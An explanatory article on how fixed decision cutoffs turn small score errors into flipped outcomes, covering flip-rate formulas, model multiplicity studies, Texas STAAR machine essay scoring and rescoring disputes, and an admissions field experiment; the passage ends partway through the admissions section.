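# How hard decision thresholds amplify small errors in AI scores and classifiers

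## How a cutoff turns a small score error into a different outcome

In many automated decisions, a model gives each case a numerical score, and a rule compares the score with a fixed cutoff, often called a threshold, to decide the outcome. Essay-grading software produces a mark, and a school system sets the mark a pupil needs. Face-matching software produces a similarity value, and a police force sets the value that counts as a match. A slightly different photograph or model usually gives a slightly different score. Because there are only two possible outcomes, even a tiny error can reverse the outcome when the score is close enough to the cutoff.

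*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, distinguishes estimating the chance of rain tomorrow from deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more. The forecast is 51%, but with perfect instruments it would have been 48%. Score error is the difference between the score a case receives and the score an error-free measurement would give, which here is three points. An error this small would matter little for most uses of the forecast, but here the person takes an umbrella they would otherwise have left at home. A flip is a change of outcome caused by score error, with the case itself unchanged. This flip is a false positive because the error raised the score above the cutoff. An error in the other direction, from a true 51% down to 48%,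 would produce a false negative.

It rains on about half of the days with a true 48% chance of rain, so rain on one of them does not make the 51% reading right.

### Where score error comes from

Measurement noise is the oldest source of score error. An exam might sample a candidate's knowledge with fifty questions, and another fifty would give a somewhat different mark. Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, starts from the point that any test that isn't perfectly reliable will put some people on the wrong side of its pass mark.

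Machine-learning models add errors of their own. Retraining a model on a fresh sample of data produces a slightly different model. Even when the data is identical, the same person gets different scores if the training method starts from random numbers, as many do, and engineers change the "seed" that determines those numbers. A vendor's update can also replace the model. Some language models give different answers when run twice on the same input.

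A model is miscalibrated when its scores don't match the actual frequency of positive cases. In a calibrated model, about 20% of the cases with a score of 20% turn out positive. A miscalibrated model can still rank cases well, but because its scores run too high or too low, a fixed cutoff falls in the wrong place in the ranking.

Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can also change an outcome. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for hiring software that sorts fairness statistics into pass, investigate and fail. One of those statistics passes at 0.05 or below. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so a result that should equal 0.05 may be stored as 0.050000000000000044. A strict comparison then moves it from pass to investigate because of an error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The paper recommends rounding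 to a fixed number of significant digits, four to six for example, before comparing. The problem arises only when the true value equals the cutoff, but that can easily happen when the statistic is a ratio of whole numbers, such as 25 candidates out of 500.

### Random error, a shifted scale and a moved cutoff

People use "threshold problem" for three things, each with its own arithmetic and remedy. Random error raises some scores and lowers others, so it produces both false positives and false negatives. A shift of the whole scale raises or lowers every score, so any outcomes that change do so in the same direction. A deliberate move of the cutoff changes the standard but not the scores.

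Moving the cutoff is a policy choice, so the label changes it causes are not flips due to score error. By default, scikit-learn labels a case positive when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5. Its guide gives an insurance example in which the cutoff that best serves the business is around 0.02. The model produces the same probabilities with either cutoff, but some cases get different labels.

It can be hard to tell from one patient whether a model's scores are systematically shifted or just differ randomly from those of other models. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models on the records of 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. With the cutoff set at a 2% risk, ridge regression flagged one patient at 2.8%, while a neural network (1.2%) and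 ordinary logistic regression (1.1%) did not. The ridge model put every patient in the dataset above 2%, so it caught all the clots but cleared none of the patients without one. Ridge regression deliberately pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which raises the lowest risks. The patient's result therefore had more to do with the model's lowest scores being above the cutoff than with anything random about the case.

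Moving a cutoff to make up for random error can increase the total number of wrong decisions, as Rudner's exam example shows. In a simulated fifty-question test with a pass mark of −0.25 and a population with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, measurement error wrongly passes 6.5% of all examinees and wrongly fails 5.0%. Lowering the working pass mark to −0.40 cuts wrongful fails to 2.7% but raises wrongful passes to 9.8%, so total errors rise from 11.5% to 12.5%. Rudner calls it misguided to lower the mark because of test error, since error raises a score as often as it lowers one. That seems slightly too strong, because a school that regards a wrongful fail as much worse than a wrongful pass has a reason to accept the trade, though it shouldn't expect fewer mistakes overall. Adding ten well-chosen questions reduces both kinds of mistake, to 4.8% and 3.6%, because it makes scores near the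 pass mark more precise.

### How many outcomes flip

With a cutoff of 600 points, an error of +7 changes the outcome only if the true score is between 593 and 600. Below 593 the case still fails, and above 600 it would have passed anyway. An error of −7 changes the outcome only if the true score is between 600 and 607. In general, an error of size |e| can change the outcome only for cases whose true scores are within |e| points of the cutoff on one side.

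How many cases are in the strip depends on how crowded the line is. The density at the cutoff, written f(c), is the share of all cases per point of score at that spot. If the strip is narrow enough for cases to be spread about evenly across it, it holds a share f(c) × |e| of them. Averaging over all the errors that occur gives the central approximation:

flip rate ≈ f(c) × average |e|

When errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ, their average absolute size is σ × √(2/π), or about 0.80σ. So:

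flip rate ≈ 0.80 × f(c) × σ

The approximation works when errors are small compared with the spread of the scores, and it should use the value of σ near the cutoff. Rudner's exam is a fairly demanding test because the standard error there (0.393) is about two-fifths of the population's standard deviation. The density at the cutoff of −0.25 is 0.387, so the formula gives 12.1%, compared with Rudner's 11.5%. The approximation is much more accurate for smaller errors.

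In practice nobody has the error-free scores. What an organisation can do is score everyone twice and count how often the outcomes differ. They differ when the cutoff falls between the two scores, and since each score carries its own error, the typical gap between them is larger than either error alone. If the errors are independent, the gap has standard deviation σ√2 and an average size of about 1.13σ:

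disagreement between two runs ≈ 1.13 × f(c) × σ

Exam researchers have separate names for the two quantities. Lee (2008) uses "classification consistency" for agreement between repeated measurements and "classification accuracy" for agreement with the true classification. Confusing them overstates the error rate by about 41%. It can also understate the error rate, because comparing two runs cannot reveal errors they share.

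Suppose 100,000 people apply, their true scores are normally distributed with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, and the cutoff is 600. About 15,870 of them have true scores above the cutoff. Each person's reported score includes an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 10, which is small by the standards of most exams. The density of true scores at 600 is 0.00242 per point, so the flip rate is 0.80 × 0.00242 × 10, or 1.93%.

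| What happens | Outcomes changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random error, standard deviation 10, compared with true scores | about 1,930 | about 1,025 wrongly pass, 905 wrongly fail |
| Two independent noisy runs, compared with each other | about 2,730 | both |
| Every score rises by 10 points | about 2,540 | all from fail to pass |
| The cutoff drops to 590 and scores stay error-free | about 2,540 | all from fail to pass, by design |

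Wrongful passes outnumber wrongful fails because more people are just below 600 than just above it. The last two rows match because adding ten points to every score has the same effect on who passes as lowering the cutoff by ten points. Lowering every score by ten points would make about 2,300 more people fail, so 2,500 is a reasonable round figure for a ten-point shift in either direction. A ten-point shift changes more outcomes than random error with a standard deviation of ten, partly because many random errors are much smaller than ten points.

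The average chance of a flip is 1.93%, but the chance is much higher near the cutoff. A person whose true score is exactly 600 has a 50% chance of ending up on either side. The chance of a flip is 31% at five points from the cutoff, 16% at ten points, and 2% at twenty. About 4,840 applicants have a true score within ten points of the cutoff, and roughly 1,530 of them flip, just under a third. The other 95,000 applicants account for the remaining 400 flips.

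Moving the cutoff changes how many outcomes flip, even if the scores are equally accurate. About 3,200 outcomes flip at a cutoff of 500, where applicants are most concentrated, compared with only about 430 at 700. But far fewer people pass at 700, and score errors wrongly fail 8% of those who deserve to pass, up from 6% at a cutoff of 600. A selective institution can therefore report a very low flip rate among all applicants while wrongly rejecting a larger share of the people it meant to choose.

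### Equally accurate models that disagree

The random error in the example came from an imagined noisy measurement, but in machine learning much of it comes from the choice of model. Several models can have about the same overall accuracy and still disagree on individual cases. Researchers call this model multiplicity or predictive multiplicity, and they call a group of comparably good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

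Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, explain why predictive multiplicity is so common. A model that gets 22% of cases wrong could, in principle, get a different 22% wrong and have the same accuracy. Who is misclassified then depends on choices about data, settings and seeds that cannot be made on accuracy alone. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines multiplicity more generally. Two models exhibit it when they are within a set tolerance of each other on every chosen performance measure but differ by more than a set amount on something else. That difference may be in their explanations, fairness or predictions, though only a difference in predictions can change a person's outcome.

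Some measures of multiplicity compare scores and others compare outcomes, and the two kinds can rank the same cases in opposite order. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists both kinds. One is the prediction range, the gap between the highest and lowest probability that comparable models give a case. Another is pairwise disagreement, the average rate at which two of the models decide the case differently. In the thrombosis study, one patient's estimated risk ran from 3% to 37% depending on the technique, but the outcome stayed the same because every estimate was above the 2% cutoff. Another patient's estimates from three models ranged only from 1.1% to 2.8%, but the outcome changed because they fell on both sides of the cutoff.

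Frohnapfel and colleagues propose the conflict ratio, the share of all comparable models that give the minority prediction for a given case. It is 0 when every model agrees and 0.5 when they split evenly. They also measure the share of people in the whole dataset whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level. They base their argument partly on the EU's AI Act, which calls for providers of high-risk systems to give information about accuracy for specific persons as well as overall. They think conflict ratios are one way to supply this information, so that whoever uses the system can see which individual results are too unstable to rely on.

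How much disagreement a developer finds between comparably accurate models depends on what the developer varies in training. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which half the cases were impossible to call, so good models should split evenly on them. Ten thousand models trained on the same sample with different settings and seeds agreed on many of those cases, so much of the expected disagreement did not appear. Two hundred models trained on resampled data showed most of it. The experiments counted any model within ten percentage points of the best accuracy as comparable, which is generous, and a stricter limit would probably reveal less disagreement.

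There is also evidence that the problem can be smaller than the number of available models suggests. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies scores that estimate whether people will reoffend after release, finds that many distinct and equally good models may exist while their predictions largely overlap, leaving much less arbitrariness than worst-case analysis implies. It also suggests that the right response depends on where the disagreement lies relative to the cutoff. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictions varied most near decision boundaries, and disproportionately for people from minority groups. If that holds widely, errors are largest where they can flip outcomes, and the people near the cutoff are not a random cross-section.

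### Measured flip rates

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained each type of model 100 times, scored the same 10,000 simulated patients with every version, and compared each patient's predicted risk with a treatment cutoff of about 53%. A patient's "empirical decision flip rate" is the share of all possible pairs of versions in which the two versions put the patient on opposite sides of the cutoff.

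This is the two-run comparison again, applied to one person. It gives larger numbers than the conflict ratio for the same instability, so figures from different studies need converting before anyone compares them:

| Share of versions that put the case above the cutoff | Conflict ratio (smaller side) | Decision flip rate (pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% |
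| 99% | 1% | 2% |

With 500 training cases, Miller and Blume's models had similar average accuracy, from 72.4% to 73.8% across model types. But for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, just under the cutoff, the flip rate was 30% for a logistic regression and 40% for the larger of two neural networks. For patients with a true risk between 20% and 30%, the rates were 0% and 2%. With ten times as much training data, the flip rates just under the cutoff fell to 10% and 16%, while accuracy was still about 74% for every model type.

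Those flips came from drawing new training data each time. Miller and Blume also held the data fixed and changed only the random seed. The larger network then had a flip rate of 6% just below the cutoff with 500 training cases and 7% with 5,000, so more data did not help. The logistic regression never flipped because its training method involved no randomness. Miller and Blume describe the instability from seeds as comparable to that from new data, which fits their results better for the larger training set. With 5,000 cases, the range of risk scores for a typical near-cutoff patient was 9 percentage points wide from seeds and 15 from new data. With 500 cases, it was 14 points wide from seeds and 49 from new data.

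They then repeated the exercise on records from a large trial of heart-attack treatments. About 7% of those patients died within 30 days, and the cutoff was also about 7%. The risk scores varied most for the patients at highest risk, who were far above the cutoff, so much of that variation changed no decision. A doctor might still care whether a patient's risk is 30% or 45%, but the decision under the cutoff rule is the same.

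The clearest example of how flips spread over a real set of cases comes from manufacturing. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, studied 880 measured dimensions of manufactured parts. Engineers compute a capability index from a sample of parts to estimate how comfortably a production process keeps a dimension within its tolerance, and a common rule approves the process if the index is at least 1.33. With the study's 32 measurements per dimension, the index has a standard error of roughly 0.18.

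To test how stable each approval was, they drew 5,000 new samples of 32 from each dimension's measurements, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the decision for each sample. The flip rate is the share of samples that gave the less common decision, whether approval or rejection, which is the same idea as the conflict ratio. The median flip rate was zero, so for at least half of the dimensions every sample gave the same decision. But 7.84% of dimensions had a flip rate above 20%, and 4.77% had one above 30%.

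The approximation predicts that pattern. About 11% of the dimensions had an index within 0.29 of the cutoff, which implies a density of about 0.2 per unit of the index. Multiplying by 0.80 and by 0.18 gives an average flip rate of around 3%, which combines a great many rates of zero with a few near 50%. A model of acute kidney injury in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* follows the same pattern. Its developers had data on 20,413 people, and at a cutoff of 10% risk the probability of misclassification averaged 2.2%, with a median of zero and a maximum of 50%.

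Taking more measurements narrows the zone around the cutoff where the result is in doubt, but doesn't remove it. Jiang and Yang prove that when a process sits exactly on the cutoff, its chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows, unless the process is perfectly centred. The width of the zone shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many measurements. They suggest adding a safety margin. With 32 measurements, a factory that requires a measured index of 1.62 will approve a process whose true index is 1.33 only about 5% of the time. Raising the cutoff this way reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

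How small an error looks also depends on the scale. A follow-up paper, *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (Jiang and Yang, 2026), converts the index into an estimated rate of defective parts. Near an index of 1.33, its formula implies that a 1% error in the estimated spread of the process changes the estimated defect rate by about 17%, so the same error looks much larger as a defect rate than as an index. Converting the score doesn't change the number of flips, provided the factory converts the cutoff too, because each part stays on the same side of it.

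### What a flip costs, and who pays

The organisation that runs a cutoff may have little reason to notice any of this. Suppose it sets the cutoff where it is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, and cases matter more to it the further they lie from that point. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) shows that the organisation's loss from each mistaken decision then equals the distance between the case's true value and the cutoff. Most mistakes involve cases near the cutoff, so the loss from each of them is small.

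The total follows from the flip formula. The flip rate is 0.80 × f(c) × σ, and for normal errors the average flipped case lies about 0.63σ from the cutoff. Multiplying the two gives

loss per case ≈ f(c) × σ² / 2

In the example with 100,000 applicants, the loss comes to 0.12 points per applicant, or about 12,100 points in all. Perfect scoring would have selected people whose scores exceed the cutoff by a combined 833,000 points, so the noise reduces the benefit of selection by about 1.5%. The average true score of those who pass drops from 652.5 to 651.4, a change an admissions office would struggle to see in its records. Because the loss depends on the square of the error, halving the scoring error halves the number of flips but removes three-quarters of the loss, which weakens the case for reducing the error further.

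Lu and Smits prove that more noise can raise the average quality of the selected group even as the loss grows. With independent normal errors and a fixed cutoff, this happens when error-free scoring would select more than about 80% of cases. Noise then excludes more cases than it admits. Many of the excluded cases are acceptable but below the group's average, so the average of the selected group rises. An organisation that judges its scoring by the quality of the cases it accepted could mistake this for an improvement.

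The effect of score errors depends on whether the institution has a fixed cutoff or a fixed number of places. With a fixed number of places, the institution adjusts the cutoff to fill them, and Lu and Smits show that noise can then never raise the average of the selected group. Every wrongful acceptance also displaces someone. If the institution in the example had exactly as many places as deserving applicants, about 960 people would wrongly get in and take the places of as many deserving applicants.

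The loss is small only if the consequences don't jump at the cutoff. If a part that falls just short of a contract's requirement triggers the same penalty as one that falls far short, the loss grows with the number of flipped decisions and is no longer small.

Which side of a cutoff a score falls on nearly always matters to the person being scored. Medicine can be an exception, because the same person can set the cutoff and live with the result. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. The model's ordinary formula gives him a risk of 5.1%, and a calculation that allows for uncertainty in the model gives 4.7%. The recommendation reverses, but by his own account he is indifferent between having the biopsy and not having it at a risk of 5%,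 so either recommendation leaves him about equally well off in expectation.

If a small error rejects an applicant with a true score of 601, she loses her place entirely, while the institution loses only one point of quality. Such errors wrongly reject about 905 people in the example, roughly one in eighteen of those who deserved to pass, and each of them also loses a place.

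## Machine-scored school essays in Texas

Texas applies several successive cutoffs to the same test scores. Pupils take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR, every year from third grade, at about age eight, into high school. Each pupil's score determines whether they pass, and the school's A-to-F grade depends largely on its pupils' results. If a school gets five failing grades in a row, the state must close it or replace the district's elected board. Since December 2023, a computer program that the Texas Education Agency (TEA) calls an automated scoring engine has scored most of the written answers.

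Texas turned to software because a state law limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the test's points from 2023. Pupils wrote about 15.8 million answers in 2024, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' ruling in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), a lawsuit over school ratings. The Texas Education Agency (TEA) has 21 days to report results, and it estimated that scoring all answers by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The Texas Tribune reported that the agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

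### How the engine scores an essay

Each reading test has one essay and two shorter written answers. When humans score the essay, two readers each give up to three points for ideas and up to two for conventions, such as spelling and grammar, so the total runs from 0 to 10.

The engine copies this arrangement. For each part of the mark, the testing company Cambium Assessment trained one model to predict the first reader's score and another to predict the second's, according to the Texas Education Agency's technical report on the reading tests, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The engine combines their probabilities and awards the most probable total. An essay with a 45% chance of 3 points for ideas and a 40% chance of 4 gets a 3, and so does an essay with a 99% chance of 3. Only the 3 goes into the pupil's total, so this is the first step at which information about possible error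 is lost.

The marking rules also contain a cutoff, because an essay that gets zero for ideas automatically gets zero for conventions. Suppose both readers find the ideas just good enough for one point and the conventions worth two. The essay gets 6 out of 10. If both had found the ideas slightly too weak for one point, it would get 0.

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how an automated engine scores every English-language answer first, and humans then score at least 25% of them. (Humans score all the answers on the Spanish version.) About 10% of answers go to humans at random, as a check on the engine, and some go because their vocabulary or scores look unusual. Others go because of "low confidence", which means they fall in the lowest tenth on a separate model's estimate of how likely the engine's score is to match a human's.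 These answers are often on the border between two score points. When a human scores an answer, that score overrides the engine's.

Texas has an abstention band, a range in which the engine doesn't decide, around the boundaries between essay points but not around the pass mark. If a pupil is one point short of passing and the engine's confidence in its score for each answer is high, a human reads those answers only if the random check picks them.

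In spring 2024 the engine alone scored about 72% of 9.69 million reading answers. Cambium retrained it on that spring's answers and rescored everything with the new version. Each version flagged roughly 10% of answers for low confidence, but together they sent about 16% to humans. Apparently they flagged largely different answers. This is another example of model multiplicity, but here the choice of model affects which answers a human reads.

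In spring 2024 the engine gave a zero, with no human check, to essays of eight words or fewer and to essays that copied 80% of their text from the reading passage or the instructions. Those two rules covered 8.6% of all essays and 15% of third graders' essays. Most eight-word essays probably deserve a zero, but neither rule sends borderline essays to a human. If the software misapplies a rule, the zero stands unless someone pays for a review.

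### How often the engine and humans agree

TEA requires the engine to agree with human scorers about as often as they agree with each other. On the one-point questions, where pupils rewrite a sentence, it matches the human score 93% to 98% of the time. Essays are much harder to score consistently. The table gives the range across eight grades and both parts of the mark.

| Exact agreement on one part of an essay | Random sample | Low-confidence essays |
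|---|---|---|
| Engine and final human score (scales of 0–4 and 0–6) | 49–61% | 27–50% |
| Two human readers (scales of 0–2 and 0–3) | 60–74% | 48–63% |
| One of the engine's models and one human reader (scales of 0–2 and 0–3) | 60–76% | 41–65% |

The first row looks worse than the second partly because it uses a longer scale, which makes an exact match harder. On the same scale, one of the engine's models agrees with a human about as often as another human does. The engine's average essay marks were within a tenth of a standard deviation of the human averages in every grade, so its errors looked mostly random rather than consistently too high or too low.

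The engine scores low-confidence essays poorly, and human scorers also agree with each other less on them. Sending these essays to humans therefore makes the scores only somewhat more reliable.

The Texas Education Agency's approval of the engine depends on a cutoff too. On short-answer questions, the engine's agreement with humans may be at most 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two humans. One tenth-grade question failed a check on 1,919 answers, with a gap of 7.1 points, but passed on the full random sample of about 45,000, with a gap of 4.6 points. The agency relied on the larger sample when it reported that every question had met the standard.

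### From essay points to a school's grade

The Texas Education Agency (TEA) adds up each pupil's points, converts the total to a scale score, and sorts pupils into levels. The passing levels, from lowest to highest, are "Approaches", "Meets" and "Masters". In spring 2025, 76% of third graders reached at least Approaches in reading, 49% reached at least Meets and 22% reached Masters, according to TEA's *2025 STAAR Results* (2025). A pupil who misses Approaches by one point and a pupil who misses it by twenty get the same label. By the flip formula, the number of wrong labels depends on how many pupils are close to each of the three cutoffs.

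A school's rating depends on the share of pupils at each level, measures of improvement and, for high schools, measures of readiness for college and work. TEA puts the result on a 100-point scale and converts it to a letter grade, with 79 a C and 80 a B. The last cutoff is five failing years. Before then, the state's education commissioner can appoint a conservator to oversee a struggling school or district. After the August 2026 ratings, Dey and Edison (2026), in *Schools persistently failing Texas standards risk state control*, counted at least five districts, including Austin, that were moving towards sanctions.

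Error can shrink along this chain, because random scoring errors partly cancel when pupils' results are combined into a school's pass rate. Suppose scoring error changes the pass-or-fail result for 20 of a school's 400 pupils (5%), and each change is equally likely to go either way. The school's pass rate is then typically wrong by about 1.1 percentage points (the square root of 20, divided by 400). At a school with 100 pupils and the same 5% of results changed, the typical error is 2.2 points. But if the scoring is slightly too harsh on everyone and all the changes are from pass to fail, none of them cancel, and the pass rate is 5 points too low at a school of any size.

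A letter-grade cutoff then amplifies any remaining error, but only for schools close to it. One essay point can change a school's grade only if the pupil's score is next to a level cutoff and the school's score is next to a letter-grade cutoff. Very few errors meet both conditions. One that does affects everyone at the school, and readers can't tell from the letter how close the school was to the cutoff.

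### The 2025 rescoring requests

A parent or district can pay $50 for a human to rescore a pupil's written answer. TEA waives the fee if the score changes, and it never lowers a score on review. In 2025 the Dallas school district submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring, and 35% of the scores rose, according to *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), a Dallas Morning News story in the Longview News-Journal. The year before, the district requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers, and about 43% of the scores rose. Districts across Texas had submitted roughly 21,600 reading tests by the end of July 2025, and nearly 6,200 of the scores, or 28%, had changed by then.

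Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas accounted for 59 of those tests. Scores rose on 22 of them, and seven pupils went from failing their English exam to passing it. The other 15 corrections did not turn a fail into a pass. Some of the seven pupils no longer had to take remedial English, which let one stay in a class period with the basketball team and another fit in an advanced course.

Rescoring also moved schools across letter-grade cutoffs in Arlington, another large district. The district's first 2025 ratings left out 4,370 rescoring requests that it said it had submitted on time, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. It appealed, and TEA regraded about 4,300 tests by hand. Six schools then gained a letter grade, including Berry Elementary, which went from F to D, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. Another 38 schools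 gained points but kept the same letter grade, and the district's overall score rose from 76 to 77, still a C. Commissioner Mike Morath acknowledged errors in how TEA had processed some of the scores.

Arlington paid more than $170,000 for the review. The usual fee is $50 for each unchanged score, which implies that about 3,400 scores stayed the same and at most about 900, around a fifth of the total, rose.

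### What a one-sided review can show

Districts choose which tests to send for rescoring and have good reason to choose pupils just below a cutoff, so these percentages don't measure the engine's overall error rate. Arlington's superintendent, Matt Smith, told CBS News that many of the pupils were "in a marginal range". Because scores can't fall, the results also never include the essays that a second reader would have marked lower.

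Even if essays were picked for rescoring at random, ordinary disagreement between two readers would raise many scores. In 2024, the engine and the human scorers disagreed on each part of an essay 39% to 51% of the time. Their averages were close, so the human mark was probably higher in about half of those cases. A new human reading of a randomly chosen essay would therefore raise each part of the mark about 20% to 25% of the time. If agreement was similar in 2025, the statewide figure of 28% is roughly what an unbiased engine would produce, and districts that picked their best cases would probably see a higher rate.

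The third-grade results are harder to attribute to chance. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts sent in for rescoring. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 rose, and in nearly 40% of cases the increase was at least four points out of ten. If two readings differ only at random, no more than half of a random sample should go up. The districts' choice of essays could raise that share, because a zero can't be marked down. If a district sent only zeros, every changed score would be an increase. Some of the large increases could also come from the rule that a zero for ideas means a zero overall, or from the automatic zeros for short or copied essays. That explanation is a guess, but something more specific than ordinary disagreement does seem to have gone wrong in third grade.

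A review that can only raise scores also lowers the standard for passing. Suppose a test's whole score comes from one reading with normally distributed error, and each pupil then gets a second, independent reading and keeps the better score. For a pupil whose true score is exactly on the pass mark, the chance of passing rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of a wrongful fail for a pupil one standard error above the mark drops from 16% to under 3%, but the chance of a wrongful pass for a pupil one standard error below it rises from 16% to 29%. On average, the better of two readings is 0.56 standard errors above the true score.

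Texas may well prefer this trade, but only some pupils get it. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson, thought few parents at his school, where most families have low incomes, would risk $50 on a second opinion. Dallas took the risk for them, which would cost about $176,000 if it paid for every score that didn't change. Two pupils can therefore write equally good essays and get different results because only one's district budgeted for appeals. The $50 fee is also far more than routine hand-scoring would cost. If humans could score the roughly 12 million answers that the engine handles alone for $15 million to $20 million, each answer would cost less than $2.

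### The state's reply and the 2025 ruling

TEA has responded to complaints by saying that essay scores vary whether a person or a machine assigns them. Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district, questioned the results after about 37% of her 79 rescoring requests led to higher scores. An official replied that districts usually send only tests with a reasonable chance of a higher score, and that both human and machine scores had changed on review. The official attributed the changes to the scoring scale and "the inherent variability in evaluating writing", an explanation that the agreement rates support.

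Rinehart accepted the point about variability but objected that the rating system "does not account for variability or error-margin at all". This seems the stronger argument. If two competent readers often give the same essay different marks, any rule that treats a 79 and an 80 as different grades should be used with care. TEA's defence of the engine does not address this.

Five school districts, later joined by 28 more, sued to stop TEA from publishing its 2024 ratings, arguing in part that the scoring engine was unreliable. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled against them on 3 July 2025. The districts had cited their success in getting scores raised through rescoring. The court answered that rescoring can show whether a human and the engine agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

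The court is correct that a human scorer's disagreement can't show that the engine is wrong, but the same reasoning limits the state's own evidence. TEA trains the engine on human scores and judges it by how often it matches them, and those matches can't show that its scores are right. In practice TEA already favors the human score, which stands under its rules whenever the two differ. An error-free essay score would probably be something like the average mark from a large panel of trained readers, which nobody collects for ordinary pupils.

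State officials are generally immune from lawsuits unless they exceed their legal powers. The court held that the commissioner had not exceeded them, because Texas law leaves an expert committee to judge reliability and the committee had approved the test. The court did not find that the engine is accurate. Two committee members testified for the state, and one, Andrew Ho of Harvard, said that automated scoring does better than adding a second human reader. The districts offered only the concerns of school administrators, which the court did not accept as expert evidence. A dissenting judge would have let the districts gather more evidence before the court dismissed the case.

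### Rescoring and corrections in 2026

Requests to rescore reading answers nearly tripled in 2026, from 21,620 to 64,489, as Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. Scores rose in more than 13,300 cases, about 21% of the requests, compared with 28% in the partial figures from the previous summer. Such a fall would be expected if districts had sent their most promising cases first.

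Human scorers had given 42% of the scores that rose on review, and the engine had given 58%. Humans score only a little over a quarter of all answers, so their scores rose disproportionately often. They get the hardest answers, so they aren't necessarily worse scorers than the engine, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the engine causes most of the errors. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports TEA's preferred figure, that reviews changed the scores of less than 0.5% of all written reading answers. That isn't an error rate either, because most answers were never reviewed.

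A separate correction in September 2026 is the best evidence that the cutoffs matter more than the engine. Each year, content experts check answers in which pupils type a single number, word or short phrase, looking for any that deserve credit but don't fit the original marking rules. TEA gave the example of accepting "ferst" where the answer is "first". The experts reviewed more than 1.6 million exams, and scores rose on 1.7% of them, The Texas Tribune reported. About 27,200 pupils gained points, and nine schools and five districts moved up a letter grade.

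The automated engine had not scored any of those answers. The original marking rules were slightly too strict, and the correction could only add points, so the changes did not cancel out when TEA averaged over pupils. The Southwest district, with nearly 15,000 pupils, rose from 79, a C, to 80, a B. Central Middle School in Galveston gained six points, moving from a D to a C with a score of 75. The decisions about spelling changed very few ratings among Texas's more than 9,100 public schools and about 1,200 districts.

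The Texas Education Agency (TEA) has since started rescoring some essays without a request. *Additional STAAR Reports*, a page for test coordinators, describes a report that shows districts the old and new essay marks after an "automatic rescore". According to TEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a law that the Texas legislature passed in September 2025 will replace STAAR with a new test, the Student Success Tool, from the 2027–28 school year. The law also changes several rules for rating schools.

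## University admissions with and without a score cutoff

In Texas, fixed score cutoffs determine pupils' results, so an error in an essay mark can directly change a result. At many selective American universities, admissions officers read the whole application, including essays and recommendation letters, and judge it for themselves. Some officers now also see a score from a model. Whether an error in that score affects the applicant depends on how closely the officer follows it. One university let researchers test this on real applicants.

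### A field experiment with two models

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The tool that staff had used to organize their reading relied heavily on standardized test scores, which the university made optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. The replacement was a model trained on past decisions to predict each applicant's chance of admission. Officers saw the prediction as a decile from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the tenth of applicants with the best predicted chances. They could use it to decide which applications to read first.

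The researchers built two models with the same method and kinds of information, including grades, courses, essays and activities but not test scores or recommendation letters. Model 1 was trained on one year of applicants and Model 2 on two. On applications held back from training, Model 1 ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 86.9% of the time, and Model 2 did so 87.8% of the time. Model 2's extra year of data was older, so its small lead might not have lasted, and the university had no clear reason to prefer either model.

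The two models' results matched much less closely for individuals, as often happens with model multiplicity. The models placed 73.2% of applicants in different deciles. The average gap was 1.49 deciles across all applicants, or about two deciles among those with any gap. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.75.

For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see, and the officers didn't know which model it came from. This avoided the ethical problem of deliberately giving some applicants worse scores, because every score came from a model that the university could reasonably have used for everyone. For the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, chance alone decided whether officers saw the higher or the lower one, so a difference in admission rates between those two groups would show how much the score mattered.

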